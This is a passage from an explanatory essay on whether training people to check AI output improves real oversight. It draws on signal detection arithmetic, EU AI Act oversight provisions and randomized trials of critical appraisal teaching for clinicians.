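# Whether training people to scrutinize AI output transfers to real oversight

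## The question, the terms and the arithmetic of checking

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks a system's output during ordinary work and can reject or correct it before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspect region, or a caseworker reviews a machine-drafted decision letter before posting it. "Checker" here means anyone who does this work, whether they are called a user, annotator, reviewer, auditor or clinician.

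Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use "oversight" more broadly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they describe it as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. This includes a developer checking weeks of data for a slow decline in accuracy and a compliance officer enforcing a contract. They use "real-time oversight" for the narrower task of correcting individual outputs before harm occurs, which is what a course in spotting AI mistakes is supposed to improve.

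Laws, hospitals and AI developers rely on real-time oversight, and it fails easily. People overlook wrong outputs, or notice them but don't respond effectively. In the worst arrangement, as Gaube and colleagues point out, they are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to prevent it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also notes that developers often build these systems to decide better than human experts do, yet the same experts end up overseeing them.

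People commonly answer such doubts by promising to train the checkers. The same group said that training, and showing confidence scores beside the output, had inconsistent benefits, though it also pointed to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Medical educators have acted on a similar hope for longer. For decades they have taught doctors critical appraisal, which means judging systematically whether a study is valid, what it found and whether it applies to the case at hand.

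### What a course can change

Suppose an insurer sends its claims handlers on a half-day course about checking AI-written summaries of claim files. The course could change four things, and a study can measure each separately.

After training, the handlers may know more, such as that language models sometimes invent facts, and be able to explain this on a questionnaire. They may become more skilled and find more of the mistakes in a test set of practice summaries. They may behave differently at work, checking the summary against the original file even when they are busy. Outcomes may also improve, with the insurer paying fewer bad claims and rejecting fewer good ones.

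Improvement at one step may not carry over to the next. A handler who knows that language models invent facts may still fail to recognize an invented one, because it is written in the same fluent, confident prose as everything else. A handler who finds errors on a test, where she has time and a reason to look, may miss them at work, where she has a queue to get through. Training does not give her more time to check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people whose task demands more attention than they can spare may rely on the system's output without verifying it.

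The last step, from behaviour to outcomes, is uncertain for other reasons. Catching a wrong summary helps only if the handler can replace it with a better one, and human corrections can introduce new errors. Some of the mistakes she catches would have done no harm, or a colleague would have caught them later.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Official teaching frameworks mostly describe what people should know instead. The European Union's general framework of digital skills, DigComp 3.0, now covers AI throughout, and in June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD finished a framework of AI literacy for schools. The policy institute interface says these frameworks cover only what workers should generally know about AI. It argues that the depth of knowledge should depend on the worker's role, and that someone needs a way to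 measure it.

A change at one of the four levels does not always require a change at the levels before it. If the insurer's software prevents the handler from closing a claim until she has opened the original file, her behaviour changes even if she has learned nothing. A scaffold is an aid that is present during the checking itself, such as this software rule, a checklist, a warning signal or a ready-made critique. Scaffolds and training draw on the same money, so spending more on one leaves less for the other.

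### How far a lesson has to travel

Psychologists call the use of learning in a new situation "transfer." A demanding definition is the useful one for checkers, because they must apply what they learned in training to other material, later, in the real setting and without a prompt. These are four ways in which real checking differs from training, and a study may cover any number of them.

Suppose the insurer's course used ten summaries of car accident claims, five of which contained a planted mistake. "New material" might mean other car claims, household claims or a kind of error the teacher never showed. "Later" could mean the same afternoon or the following spring. In the real setting, staff face interruptions, a target for closed files and a manager who likes the new software.

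The missing prompt is the easiest of the four to overlook. People taking a test headed "find the errors" already know there are errors to find, which no one will tell them at work. Half the summaries in the exercise were wrong, whereas at work it may be one in twenty or one in a hundred, with nothing to mark the files that need a second look.

Researchers distinguish near transfer, between situations that closely resemble each other, from far transfer, between situations that look unrelated. Moving from car claims to household claims is fairly near transfer, while moving from claim summaries to AI-written code is far transfer. Researchers have disagreed for about a century about whether far transfer happens at all. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002) attributes the stalemate to comparisons of unlike things and proposes nine dimensions along which studies differ. Three concern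 what the learner carries over: the kind of skill, the change in performance being measured, and how much the learner has to remember unaided. Six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, whether the person works alone or with others, and the medium. Because studies vary in so many ways, the paper considers it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

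Likewise, the claim that training works for checkers is incomplete unless we know what material they were tested on, how long after training, in what setting, and whether they knew they were looking for errors.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even against other evidence. Overreliance is accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the two by treating overreliance strictly as behaviour, rather than as a feeling or an attitude. Their definition also includes delegating a task to the system when one should not have. They give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented.

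A checker may accept a faulty output because of automation bias, complacency or a habit of letting the machine do their thinking. An employer can encourage overreliance by treating the system as an authority, and a smooth interface can make checking seem unnecessary. A diligent checker may also lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. These causes look the same on a score sheet but call for different remedies. A warning about automation bias, for example, does little for someone who cannot tell a real citation from a fake one.

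Trust influences whether people intend to rely on a system, but they also rely on it to save time or reduce their workload, so reliance doesn't always rise and fall with trust. A survey in which trainees report less trust in AI after a course therefore can't reliably show how many wrong outputs they will accept.

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at how often overreliance appears among reported harms. They had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and counted a case as overreliance only when all three agreed. The number of such cases grew between 2015 and 2025 as the use of AI spread. This count is a rough guide at best, since it also rises when more people use AI or report what went wrong.

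The opposite failure is underreliance, in which a person ignores advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues rank it as the hardest of three demands on an overseer. The easiest is to take over when the system breaks down or reaches the edge of its competence, and detecting errors is harder. At its best, appropriate reliance lets person and machine together outperform either alone. A course that only makes people suspicious can help them catch more errors while moving them further from appropriate reliance, as simple arithmetic shows.

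### Errors caught, errors missed and good work rejected

In an invented case, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A checker's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, is 40%. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she rejects, is 10%. She therefore rejects 20 of the wrong outputs, misses the other 30, and rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones.

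Now she takes a course that raises her detection rate to 50% but doesn't change her false alarm rate. She catches 25 errors and misses 25, and she rejects 95 sound outputs, the same number as before.

Another colleague detects 58% of the errors but has a false alarm rate of 20%. He catches 29 errors, more than anyone so far, but also rejects 190 sound outputs.

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | d′ |
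|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 40% | 10% | 20 | 30 | 95 | 1.03 |
| After the course | 50% | 10% | 25 | 25 | 95 | 1.28 |
| The wary colleague | 58% | 20% | 29 | 21 | 190 | 1.04 |

The last column measures discrimination: the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, as distinct from being more suspicious of all of them. The measure, pronounced "d prime", comes from signal detection theory, a standard psychological account of how people pick out signals from noise:

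d′ = z(detection) − z(false alarm)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% sits at 0, 40% at −0.25 and 10% at −1.28. For the checker before her course, d′ is therefore −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. For the wary colleague it is 0.20 − (−0.84), or 1.04. The two are almost equally good at telling wrong from right, but he rejects answers more readily.

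The reasoning behind the formula goes like this. Every output strikes a checker as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs strike her as more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages. She rejects whatever exceeds some threshold of suspicion. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and rejects more good work, and the distance between the groups stays where it was. To increase the distance she has to see something in the outputs that she did not see before, because she knows more or because she looks harder. (The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, which will be only roughly true of real people.)

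So a rise in detection means little on its own. If the false alarm rate of the checker in the example had risen from 10% to about 15% during the course, her improvement in detection from 40% to 50% would have come entirely from greater wariness. A study that plants errors in every practice item and counts how many the trainees find cannot distinguish greater skill from greater wariness, because it has no correct outputs for them to reject.

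Wariness has some value. The colleague catches nine more errors than the untrained checker but also rejects 95 more sound outputs, between ten and eleven for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile where a missed error can kill a patient and a rejected output only needs a second look. But an organization that wants this result hardly needs a course, because it could instruct its staff to reject anything doubtful.

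The share of correct decisions does not settle who does best either. Someone who accepts all 1,000 outputs unread is right 95% of the time, against 88% for the trained checker and 79% for the wary one. When errors are rare, this score favors not checking at all, so the comparison must also weigh the harm from each kind of mistake. As systems improve, a checker whose rates stay the same catches fewer errors for each good output she rejects. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the untrained checker, who catches 40% of errors and rejects 10% of good outputs, would catch 4 errors and reject 99 good outputs.

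Reliable figures of this kind are hard to get from a real workplace. Nobody there knows which 50 outputs are wrong, so researchers often use seeded errors, which they insert on purpose to count who finds them. Small samples are also a problem. For one checker and 50 errors, a rise from 20 caught to 25 could easily be due to chance, so a trial needs many checkers or many errors.

An answer from a language model can also be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so researchers have to decide what to treat as an error before they can count them.

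### What European law asks of checkers

These distinctions matter legally in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has three provisions on the people who use and check AI systems. As of late 2026, only one applies.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has bound providers (who develop AI systems or put them on the market) and deployers (who use them in their work) since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates its enforcement from 2 August 2026. Article 4 originally obliged organizations to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened that duty from 27 July, a week before enforcement began. Organizations must now "take measures to support the development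 of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organization and burdened smaller enterprises in particular. In guidance from 2025, before the change, the Commission had warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. It is unclear how much of that warning still applies under the new wording.

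The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

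The Omnibus postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

The three articles differ in which of the four levels they address. Article 4 requires effort but sets no standard of knowledge that people must reach. Article 26 requires competence, and it is the most realistic of the three about the gap between skill and behaviour because it requires authority and support as well as training. Article 14 is aimed at outcomes, since its goal is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but its remedy for automation bias is awareness, which is a form of knowledge. Whether awareness makes people reject more wrong advice is an empirical question, which researchers have begun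 to test by giving wrong AI advice to physicians trained in AI literacy.

None of the three articles mentions a detection rate or a false alarm rate, or requires anyone to measure them. Technical standards could supply some of the detail, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

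## A half-day critical appraisal workshop for health professionals

Since at least 1988, long before today's AI systems, medical educators have run randomized trials of courses in checking other people's work. A doctor who reads a new study before changing a prescription is in much the same position as someone checking an AI system's output. Both are reading text that is fluent and looks authoritative but may be wrong, and both have other work waiting.

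Most critical appraisal courses take learners through a published paper with a list of questions. For a drug trial, the list might ask whether patients were randomly assigned to get the drug, how many dropped out and how large the benefit was. *Use of simulation scenarios and vote cards in teaching critical appraisal concepts* names the traditional formats as lectures and journal clubs, which are regular meetings where colleagues discuss an article. Workshops of a few hours are also common.

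Critical appraisal teaching spread with evidence-based medicine, an approach dating from 1992 in which clinicians base decisions on the best available research. Clinicians should turn a patient's problem into a question, search for studies that answer it, appraise them and apply the result. Many seemed unable to appraise studies. *Critical appraisal skills training for health care professionals* (Taylor, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) cites a survey in which only about a third of family doctors said they understood the technical terms well enough to explain them to others. Medical schools and the UK's Royal Colleges, the professional bodies for medical specialties, added appraisal to their curricula, and health services paid for courses for qualified staff.

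This expansion had little evidence behind it. When Taylor and his co-workers looked for earlier research, they found four reviews of such teaching but only one randomized trial. Medical schools had adopted this teaching largely because the argument for it was persuasive, and training in AI oversight is in roughly the same position.

### The trial in south-west England

Taylor and colleagues ran the largest randomized trial of appraisal teaching at the time. They wrote to 1,305 people working in health care in the south and west of England, and 145 applied, including general practitioners, hospital doctors, allied professionals and managers. An independent researcher used computer-generated codes to assign 73 of them to a workshop and 72 to a waiting list. People on the waiting list attended after the researchers had collected their answers, so both groups consisted of people who wanted the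 course. Nobody took a test beforehand, because a test can teach people the answers.

The workshop followed the Critical Appraisal Skills Programme, a widely used British model. A week or two in advance, participants received a clinical scenario and a systematic review, a study that gathers and assesses the existing research on a question. The organizers advised them to spend at least an hour preparing. The workshop lasted three hours. Participants listened to a talk for about an hour, appraised the review in small groups for another, and then discussed together what it meant for the scenario and voted. Three or four experienced tutors ran each session and later sent out the slides and a checklist.

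Six months later, both groups received a questionnaire and a systematic review that they had not seen in the workshop. The questionnaire had 18 knowledge items to mark as true, false or "don't know." A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and "don't know" scored zero. Totals could therefore run from −18 to +18, and blind guessing gained nothing on average. Participants also wrote a critique of the new review. Two of the researchers scored each critique from 1 to 5 on three aspects, without knowing who had attended the workshop.

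| Outcome and possible range | Workshop | Waiting list | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (−18 to +18) | 9.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 to 4.6 |
| Attitude to evidence (7 to 35) | 25.0 | 24.8 | 0.04 | −1.5 to 1.6 |
| Confidence (6 to 30) | 15.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.3 |
| Appraising a review's methods (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 to 1.9 |
| Appraising its results (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.01 to 2.4 |
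| Appraising its relevance (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 |

The adjusted difference accounts for characteristics such as age and earlier training, so it doesn't equal the gap between the two averages. The 95% interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Where it includes zero, the workshop may have had no effect.

Knowledge improved modestly, by 2.6 points, which is what someone would gain by correcting one or two wrong answers or by replacing two or three "don't knows" with right ones. The researchers described the gain as 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, below the 0.4 they had set as a moderate effect. That estimate seems too low, because scores within each group had a standard deviation of a little over 5. By that measure, 2.6 points is about half a standard deviation, and the unadjusted gap of 1.7 points is about a third.

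Participants also became better at appraising a review's results, although the confidence interval starts at 0.01 and so barely excludes zero. Their appraisal of methods, the part of the task closest to finding a hidden fault in an AI system's answer, did not clearly improve or worsen. The estimated improvement was 0.6 points on a scale that spans four points, which is compatible with both no benefit and a gain of nearly two points.

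The questionnaire also asked about reading habits. The workshop group reported using the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews, more often than the waiting list did when they had a health care problem to solve. The two groups did not clearly differ in the number of articles they reported reading, the hours they spent or most of the sources they consulted. When the researchers analysed participants by actual attendance, attendees reported reading only the abstract for a larger share of articles, a difference of 12 percentage points. This runs against the aim of a course in careful reading, but it could also mean that attendees had become quicker at discarding weak papers.

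The workshops cost the health service about £250 per person. About £140 of that paid for participants' time and expenses, £49 for tutors, £42 for the venue and £25 for administration. Small groups cost more per person, with costs ranging from £196 at a workshop with 18 people to £388 at one with five. For an employer planning similar training for people who check AI output, the largest cost is likely to be the hours staff spend away from work.

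### How far the result can be trusted

Only 44 of the 73 people assigned to the workshop returned their questionnaires, compared with 61 of the 72 on the waiting list. Even fewer returned the written appraisal: 21 from the workshop group and 43 from the waiting list. The evidence on whether the workshop improved appraisal therefore comes from fewer than a third of the people assigned to it.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that people who had taken the course may have been more reluctant to reply because they had "more to lose" by doing badly. They were unsure whether this made the workshop look better or worse. If the least successful learners didn't reply, the course would have looked more effective than it was. People who replied and people who didn't had similar characteristics at the start, but age, sex and the like are a poor guide to how well someone would have appraised a paper.

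The trial was also too small. The researchers wanted 200 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. With 145, the smallest difference they had an 80% chance of detecting rose to 0.47, assuming everyone replied. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for the questionnaires they actually received and about 0.75 for the appraisals. The trial could easily have missed a useful improvement in judging methods.

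The finding on results is fragile for other reasons. Twenty-one of the people assigned to the workshop did not attend, and the main analysis rightly kept them in the workshop group, since removing them would have undone the random assignment. When the researchers compared people by actual attendance, the gain in knowledge grew to about 3 points, but the interval for appraising results widened to include zero. They also made more than twenty comparisons without adjusting for the number, so they could expect about one to look significant by chance even if the workshop did nothing. The published standard deviation of 2.8 for the workshop group's appraisal of results must also be an error, because scores between 1 and 5 cannot have a standard deviation much above 2.

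All the participants were volunteers, about one in nine of those invited. Roughly half had formal training in statistics, and more than half had taken part in research. Volunteers may learn more than colleagues whose managers send them, though they may also have less to learn. Training everyone in an organization is also difficult. The Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden planned a day and a half of training, in 45-minute modules, for all 2,400 of its doctors. According to *The design, fate and impact of a hospital-wide training program*, cost cutting and competing demands kept the programme from reaching most of them.

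A smaller American trial did not rely on volunteers and had few missing responses. In *Evidence-based medicine training during residency*, Feldstein, Maenner and colleagues (2010) enrolled all 48 doctors in two yearly classes of internal medicine training at the University of Wisconsin. They randomly assigned 23 to a four-hour interactive workshop in a computer lab, where the doctors searched databases, judged whether articles were valid and calculated how many patients must receive a treatment for one to benefit. The other 25 did not attend. All 48 took a 25-question test six months after the workshop, and 44 took it again a year later.

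The workshop made no detectable difference to test scores. After adjustment for earlier scores, attendees scored 0.51 points higher than the comparison group at six months, with an interval from −1.04 to 2.05, and 0.07 points higher at eighteen months. The test seemed able to detect expertise, since specialists in evidence-based medicine averaged 22.9 and first-year medical students 10.9. Both groups of doctors learned something about evidence during their training, as their average score rose from 14.5 to 17.6. Attendees may have passed on what they learned to colleagues on the same wards, which would have hidden a real effect of the workshop.

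These results still allow for a gain in knowledge as large as the one in England, because the upper end of the interval at six months is more than half a standard deviation. The participants' opinions are a clearer warning about judging AI training by feedback forms. On a five-point scale, attendees rated their improvement at 4.4 or higher in every area the workshop covered and gave the workshop 4.5 overall, so an employer relying on those ratings would have called the course a success.

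Even without these problems, the English trial would have tested only part of what transfer requires. Participants had to apply the lesson to new material six months later, which is more than many studies require. But a researcher had sent them a paper and asked for a critique, which they could work on at home. Nobody observed whether they noticed weak studies unprompted during a clinic. The researchers also scored the general quality of each critique rather than counting seeded errors, so the trial gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

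### What the reviews found, and what researchers rarely measured

The English trial found no clear change in most reading habits, though this is a weak finding. It collected no data on the process of care, meaning what clinicians do for patients, such as ordering tests and giving treatments, so it has no findings on whether the workshop changed treatment. It also did not follow any patients.

Most of the literature has the same gap. The Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Does teaching critical appraisal to health professionals improve practice or patient outcomes?* (2004) summarizes a 2001 review from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. The reviewers found one eligible trial, with 44 American doctors. Knowledge of appraisal rose by 25% among the doctors who were taught and by 6% among the rest. The trial did not assess care or patients' health, and the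 reviewers advised against expanding the teaching without rigorous evaluation.

That trial, *Impact of a medical journal club on house-staff reading habits* (1988), compared a journal club averaging five sessions with a series of seminars on other topics. In the journal club group, 86% of the doctors said their reading habits had improved, compared with none in the seminar group. Such a large difference probably reflects what the doctors thought they were supposed to say as well as what they did.

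Cochrane later updated its review, *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings*, with a search for studies up to June 2011. The reviewers screened 11,057 titles and abstracts and included three trials with a total of 272 participants. Knowledge improved in two of the trials. The reviewers also looked for effects on the process of care and patient outcomes, but none of the trials evaluated either.

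SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a series that condenses reviews for health policymakers, describes the three interventions as a journal club with a half-day workshop, a package of articles and online discussion, and the English workshop. It rates the certainty of the evidence on appraisal skills as very low and lists effects on care and on patients as "not reported". More than half of the 272 participants came from the English trial, so the updated review relies mostly on the same data and adds little independent confirmation.

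Researchers have hardly studied whether short appraisal workshops change clinicians' decisions. The common summary that there is no evidence that appraisal teaching changes practice is therefore true, but it is easy to misread as meaning that researchers tested a course on thousands of clinicians and saw no change. Medicine provides neither proof that training in scrutiny fails at work nor a tested model for training people to oversee AI.

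Larger overviews also cover longer courses and other parts of evidence-based practice, such as searching for studies. In *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?*, Young, Rohwer and colleagues (2014) summarized 16 systematic reviews of 81 separate studies. They reported that a short problem-based workshop increased knowledge but not appraisal skills, while teaching that combined several methods with clinical work did better. They also warned that most studies of attitudes or behaviour relied on students' self-reports, which are an unreliable guide to lasting change.

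*What are the effects of teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)*, a 2021 update by Bala, Poklepović Peričić and colleagues, covered 22 reviews and 141 studies. Knowledge improved consistently. Skills also improved, though less reliably among people who had already qualified, and attitudes showed no consistent change. The update also reports better behaviour among both students and graduates, which seems to conflict with the English trial. But "behaviour" here includes habits such as reading and searching, and many of the reviews mixed objective measures with self-reports or did not make clear which they used.

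The size of this overview is also somewhat misleading, because 60 of the 141 studies appear in more than one review, and Bala and colleagues rated 17 of the 22 reviews as critically low in quality. Only one review reported effects on patients. It covered programmes, some lasting up to two years, that supported nurses and other staff in applying evidence to problems such as pressure ulcers and infections. Patients did better on a variety of measures, but none of those studies was randomized, and the projects also changed how staff delivered care, so the improvement does not show what teaching alone can do.

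Research on other health professions has the same imbalance. *Effectiveness of training in evidence-based medicine skills for healthcare professionals* (Hecht, Buhse and Meyer, 2016) reviewed 13 studies with 1,120 participants, mostly nurses and therapists. Training had some effect on knowledge and skills, but it was unclear whether participants applied what they had learned. *Interventions, methods and outcome measures used in teaching evidence-based practice* (Nielsen, Løwe and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies, nearly all of nursing students. Nineteen assessed knowledge, 18 skills and 17 attitudes. Eight assessed behaviour, and one assessed benefits to patients.

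*A review of journal clubs in postgraduate medical education* covers older research on doctors' reading. Doctors who had learned critical appraisal reported paying more attention to methods and being more sceptical of conclusions, but studies failed to show that they read more, or more critically. This suggests that they were warier without being better at telling sound research from unsound, which is relevant to training people to check AI output.

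### Research since 2021

Newer trials have mostly confirmed the gain in knowledge. Sasannia, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Appraisal Skills Training to Undergraduate Medical Students*, gave the questionnaire from the English trial to 256 students in Shiraz, Iran. About half of them had completed multimedia lessons and an online workshop a month earlier. The trained students averaged 12.27 for knowledge and the others 9.19. The gap was larger than in England, but the test came much sooner after the training and the participants were still in medical school.

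The same paper reports a significant, medium-sized gain in appraisal skill, but its averages do not support this. The trained group averaged 33.95 and the control group 33.4, hardly any difference given standard deviations of about 8 and 10. The paper also concludes that the teaching affected behaviour, although it measured only knowledge, attitude, confidence and appraisal skill.

*Effectiveness of clinical integrated short course training of evidence based medicine* (Awedew and Abera, 2023) reports a trial in Ethiopia that offered doctors in specialist training 16 hours of online teaching over four weeks. The trial randomized 52 doctors and analysed 44. The trained group averaged 66.4 on the knowledge test, and the waiting-list group averaged 48.4. However, the analysis excluded trainees who attended fewer than three of the four weeks, which probably removed some of the less committed doctors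 from the trained group only. At the outset, 13 of the 44 doctors said they practised evidence-based medicine. The paper doesn't report asking them again after the course, so the trial could not show whether their practice changed.

A second Ethiopian study did measure practice. *The effect of capacity building evidence-based medicine training on its implementation* compared 96 health professionals who received training with 96 who did not, and reports a net improvement of 11.4% in the practice of evidence-based medicine. Competence also rose, but background knowledge and awareness of sources did not. This is almost the reverse of the English result, and it doesn't fit the idea that a course changes practice by first adding knowledge. Because the study was not randomized, other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

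Researchers can also observe practice more directly than by questionnaire. In *A controlled trial of a seminar*, reviewers who did not know which medical students had attended the teaching read the students' write-ups to see whether they had used the literature. *Efficacy of evidence-based medicine training for primary healthcare professionals* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2018) included the management of high blood pressure among its outcomes. Neither study assigned people at random. Fei's team also compared a taught course with self-instruction, so their study cannot show whether training is better than no training.

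Self-report is still common, however. *Self-perceived knowledge, attitude, and practice of evidence-based medicine before and after training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a two-day course at a Chinese hospital using an online survey of the staff's own impressions, with no untrained group for comparison.

Other research now compares teaching methods. Howard, Diug and Ilic (2022), in *Methods of teaching evidence-based practice*, reviewed 21 randomized trials, most of them with medical students, and found no method clearly better than the rest. Bala and colleagues had already argued that the field needs no more reviews comparing teaching with no teaching. They asked instead for trials that follow people for at least a year after the course and measure clinical behaviour and patient outcomes. Clinicians still ask for more courses. *Increasing the focus on critical appraisal of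 trials*, a perspective from cancer medicine, argues that medical training teaches appraisal too little and concentrates too much on technical points. It notes that a technically sound trial can still be useless if it measured something that does not matter to patients. A checklist can miss that fault, and a person checking an AI system's output can similarly miss that an accurate answer addresses the wrong question.

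In several of these studies, participants reported using more research that others had already appraised, a change that has little to do with finding flaws. In England, the workshop group reported using the Cochrane Library more. In Wisconsin, attendees reported using Cochrane's database of reviews more at six months, but not at eighteen. At the Karolinska hospital, the share of participants who said they often used pre-appraised sources, or intended to, rose from 5% to 76%. These results are all self-reported, but they fit what Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2004. They wrote that a half-day was probably too short to change professional behaviour, and that such a workshop may be most useful for making clinicians aware that good, already appraised evidence is available.

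## Appraisal taught during clinical work, and evidence appraised in advance

Doctors taught at a workshop have to remember the lesson later on the ward. Clinically integrated teaching removes most of this gap between learning and practice, because the lesson takes place during the work and concerns patients the doctors are treating. On a ward round, someone might ask whether a patient with a clot in the leg needs a blood thinner for three months or six. The team turns this into a searchable question, looks for studies, appraises them together and decides.

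Coomarasamy and Khan (2004), in *What is the evidence that postgraduate teaching in evidence based medicine changes anything?*, compared teaching integrated into clinical work with stand-alone courses. They found 23 studies of teaching for qualified doctors, 18 on stand-alone courses and five on integrated teaching. All five studies of integrated teaching reported better behaviour. Nine of the stand-alone studies measured behaviour, and three of those found an improvement, by the reviewers' count. The reviewers concluded that the teaching should move out of the classroom.

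The contrast is weaker than these counts suggest. The reviewers compared separate studies, not doctors randomly assigned to one kind of teaching or the other. Three of the five integrated studies relied entirely on doctors' own reports of their behaviour, which in some cases meant their reading habits. One of the more objective measures came from a stand-alone course of ten workshops. Researchers analysed recorded conversations between trainees and their supervisors, and found that the trainees made more use of the ideas they had learned.

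It is also hard to tell whether doctors learned a skill or the lessons just helped with the cases at hand. In one randomized trial in the review, librarians taught doctors to search for answers to questions from that day's ward round. *Description and evaluation of an EBM curriculum using a block rotation* (Thom, Haugen and colleagues, 2004) describes a two-week rotation in which 13 family medicine trainees researched questions from the inpatient service. Lessons like these also give the ward answers, so if a patient's treatment changes, the reason may simply be that someone looked something up. Researchers would have to return after the teaching had stopped to find out whether the doctors had acquired a lasting habit.

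Awedew and Abera also called their Ethiopian course clinically integrated, although they taught it online through lectures, set problems and case discussions. They did randomly assign doctors to the course or a waiting list, and the trained doctors did better at judging whether a study was valid, the part of appraisal closest to finding faults. They averaged 20.1 points on these questions, compared with 16.2 for the waiting list, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. Excluding doctors with poor attendance may have inflated this gain too.

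### A hospital that added teaching and electronic evidence together

Few studies measure whether such teaching changes patients' treatment. *The design, fate and impact of a hospital-wide training program* cites a review of 113 studies of training in evidence-based medicine. Eleven of them measured what participants did afterwards, and four measured changes in the care participants delivered.

Straus, Ball and colleagues (2005) did look at care, in *Teaching evidence-based medicine skills can change practice in a community hospital*. The study took place on the medical wards of a district general hospital and involved 35 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients, and 12 residents, who were still training. The project offered the doctors seven one-hour sessions, a syllabus and a textbook, and put electronic evidence resources on the hospital's network. The researchers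 then examined the treatment of 483 consecutive patients admitted in the month before or the month after the project.

The share of patients who received a therapy that randomized trials had shown to be beneficial rose from 49% before the project to 62% afterwards. The reported p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24 percentage points for the rise. Among these therapies, the share based on high-quality trials also rose, from 87% to 95%. Multiplying the two shares suggests that the proportion of all patients who received a therapy backed by high-quality trials rose from about 43% to about 59%.

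This is a much better test of transfer than a questionnaire. The researchers recorded what doctors did for ordinary patients, who differed from any examples in the course, and they used consecutive admissions so that no one could choose favorable cases. The delay was short, though, because the records end a month after the project.

Without a control group, however, the rise could have other causes, such as a change in the patients. Suppose that in the first month half of them had illnesses with well-tested remedies, and 80% of this half received one. The other half had illnesses with fewer such remedies, and 18% received one, making the overall share 49%. If 70% of patients in the second month had the first kind of illness, the share would rise to 61% even if no doctor changed how they chose treatments. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result.

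Doctors may also improve for reasons unrelated to a course. In the Wisconsin trial, Feldstein and colleagues found that untrained residents, like trained ones, searched the literature and used evidence resources more over time. If they had compared only the trained residents before and after the workshop, they would have attributed that increase to the workshop. Straus and colleagues' project left less time for such changes, but doctors may have taken more care during a month when their hospital was promoting research evidence.

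A control group would deal with these problems, but it would not separate the effect of the teaching from that of the electronic resources. After the project, a patient's record would look the same whether the doctor prescribed a heart failure drug after reading a trial and judging it sound, or followed a summary on the ward computer without appraising anything.

### Evidence handed to doctors who had already decided

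Lucas, Evans and colleagues (2004), in *The Impact of Evidence on Physicians' Inpatient Treatment Decisions*, supplied evidence without teaching any skill. They randomly sampled 146 inpatients under the care of 33 attending physicians at Cook County Hospital in Chicago. Sixteen received no treatment for their main problem, which left 130.

For each patient, the researchers waited until the physician said the diagnosis and treatment were final. Within 24 hours, one of the investigators, all qualified internists, searched a fixed list of sources for evidence on every available treatment. The search began with ready-made summaries and ended with Medline, a database of journal articles. The physician received the relevant text, tables and abstracts, typically seven pages, with no commentary. Within another 36 hours, the researchers asked whether the physician had changed the treatment or would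 change it.

The physicians said yes for 23 of the 130 patients, or 18%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 24%. One cancelled a pacemaker and observed the patient instead. Another added nitroglycerin tablets for a patient with angina. For another 23 patients, the search found an alternative that the physician rejected. In 13 of these cases the physician thought the evidence did not apply to the patient, and in seven the physician found it unconvincing. In the other three, a consultant or the patient preferred the original plan.

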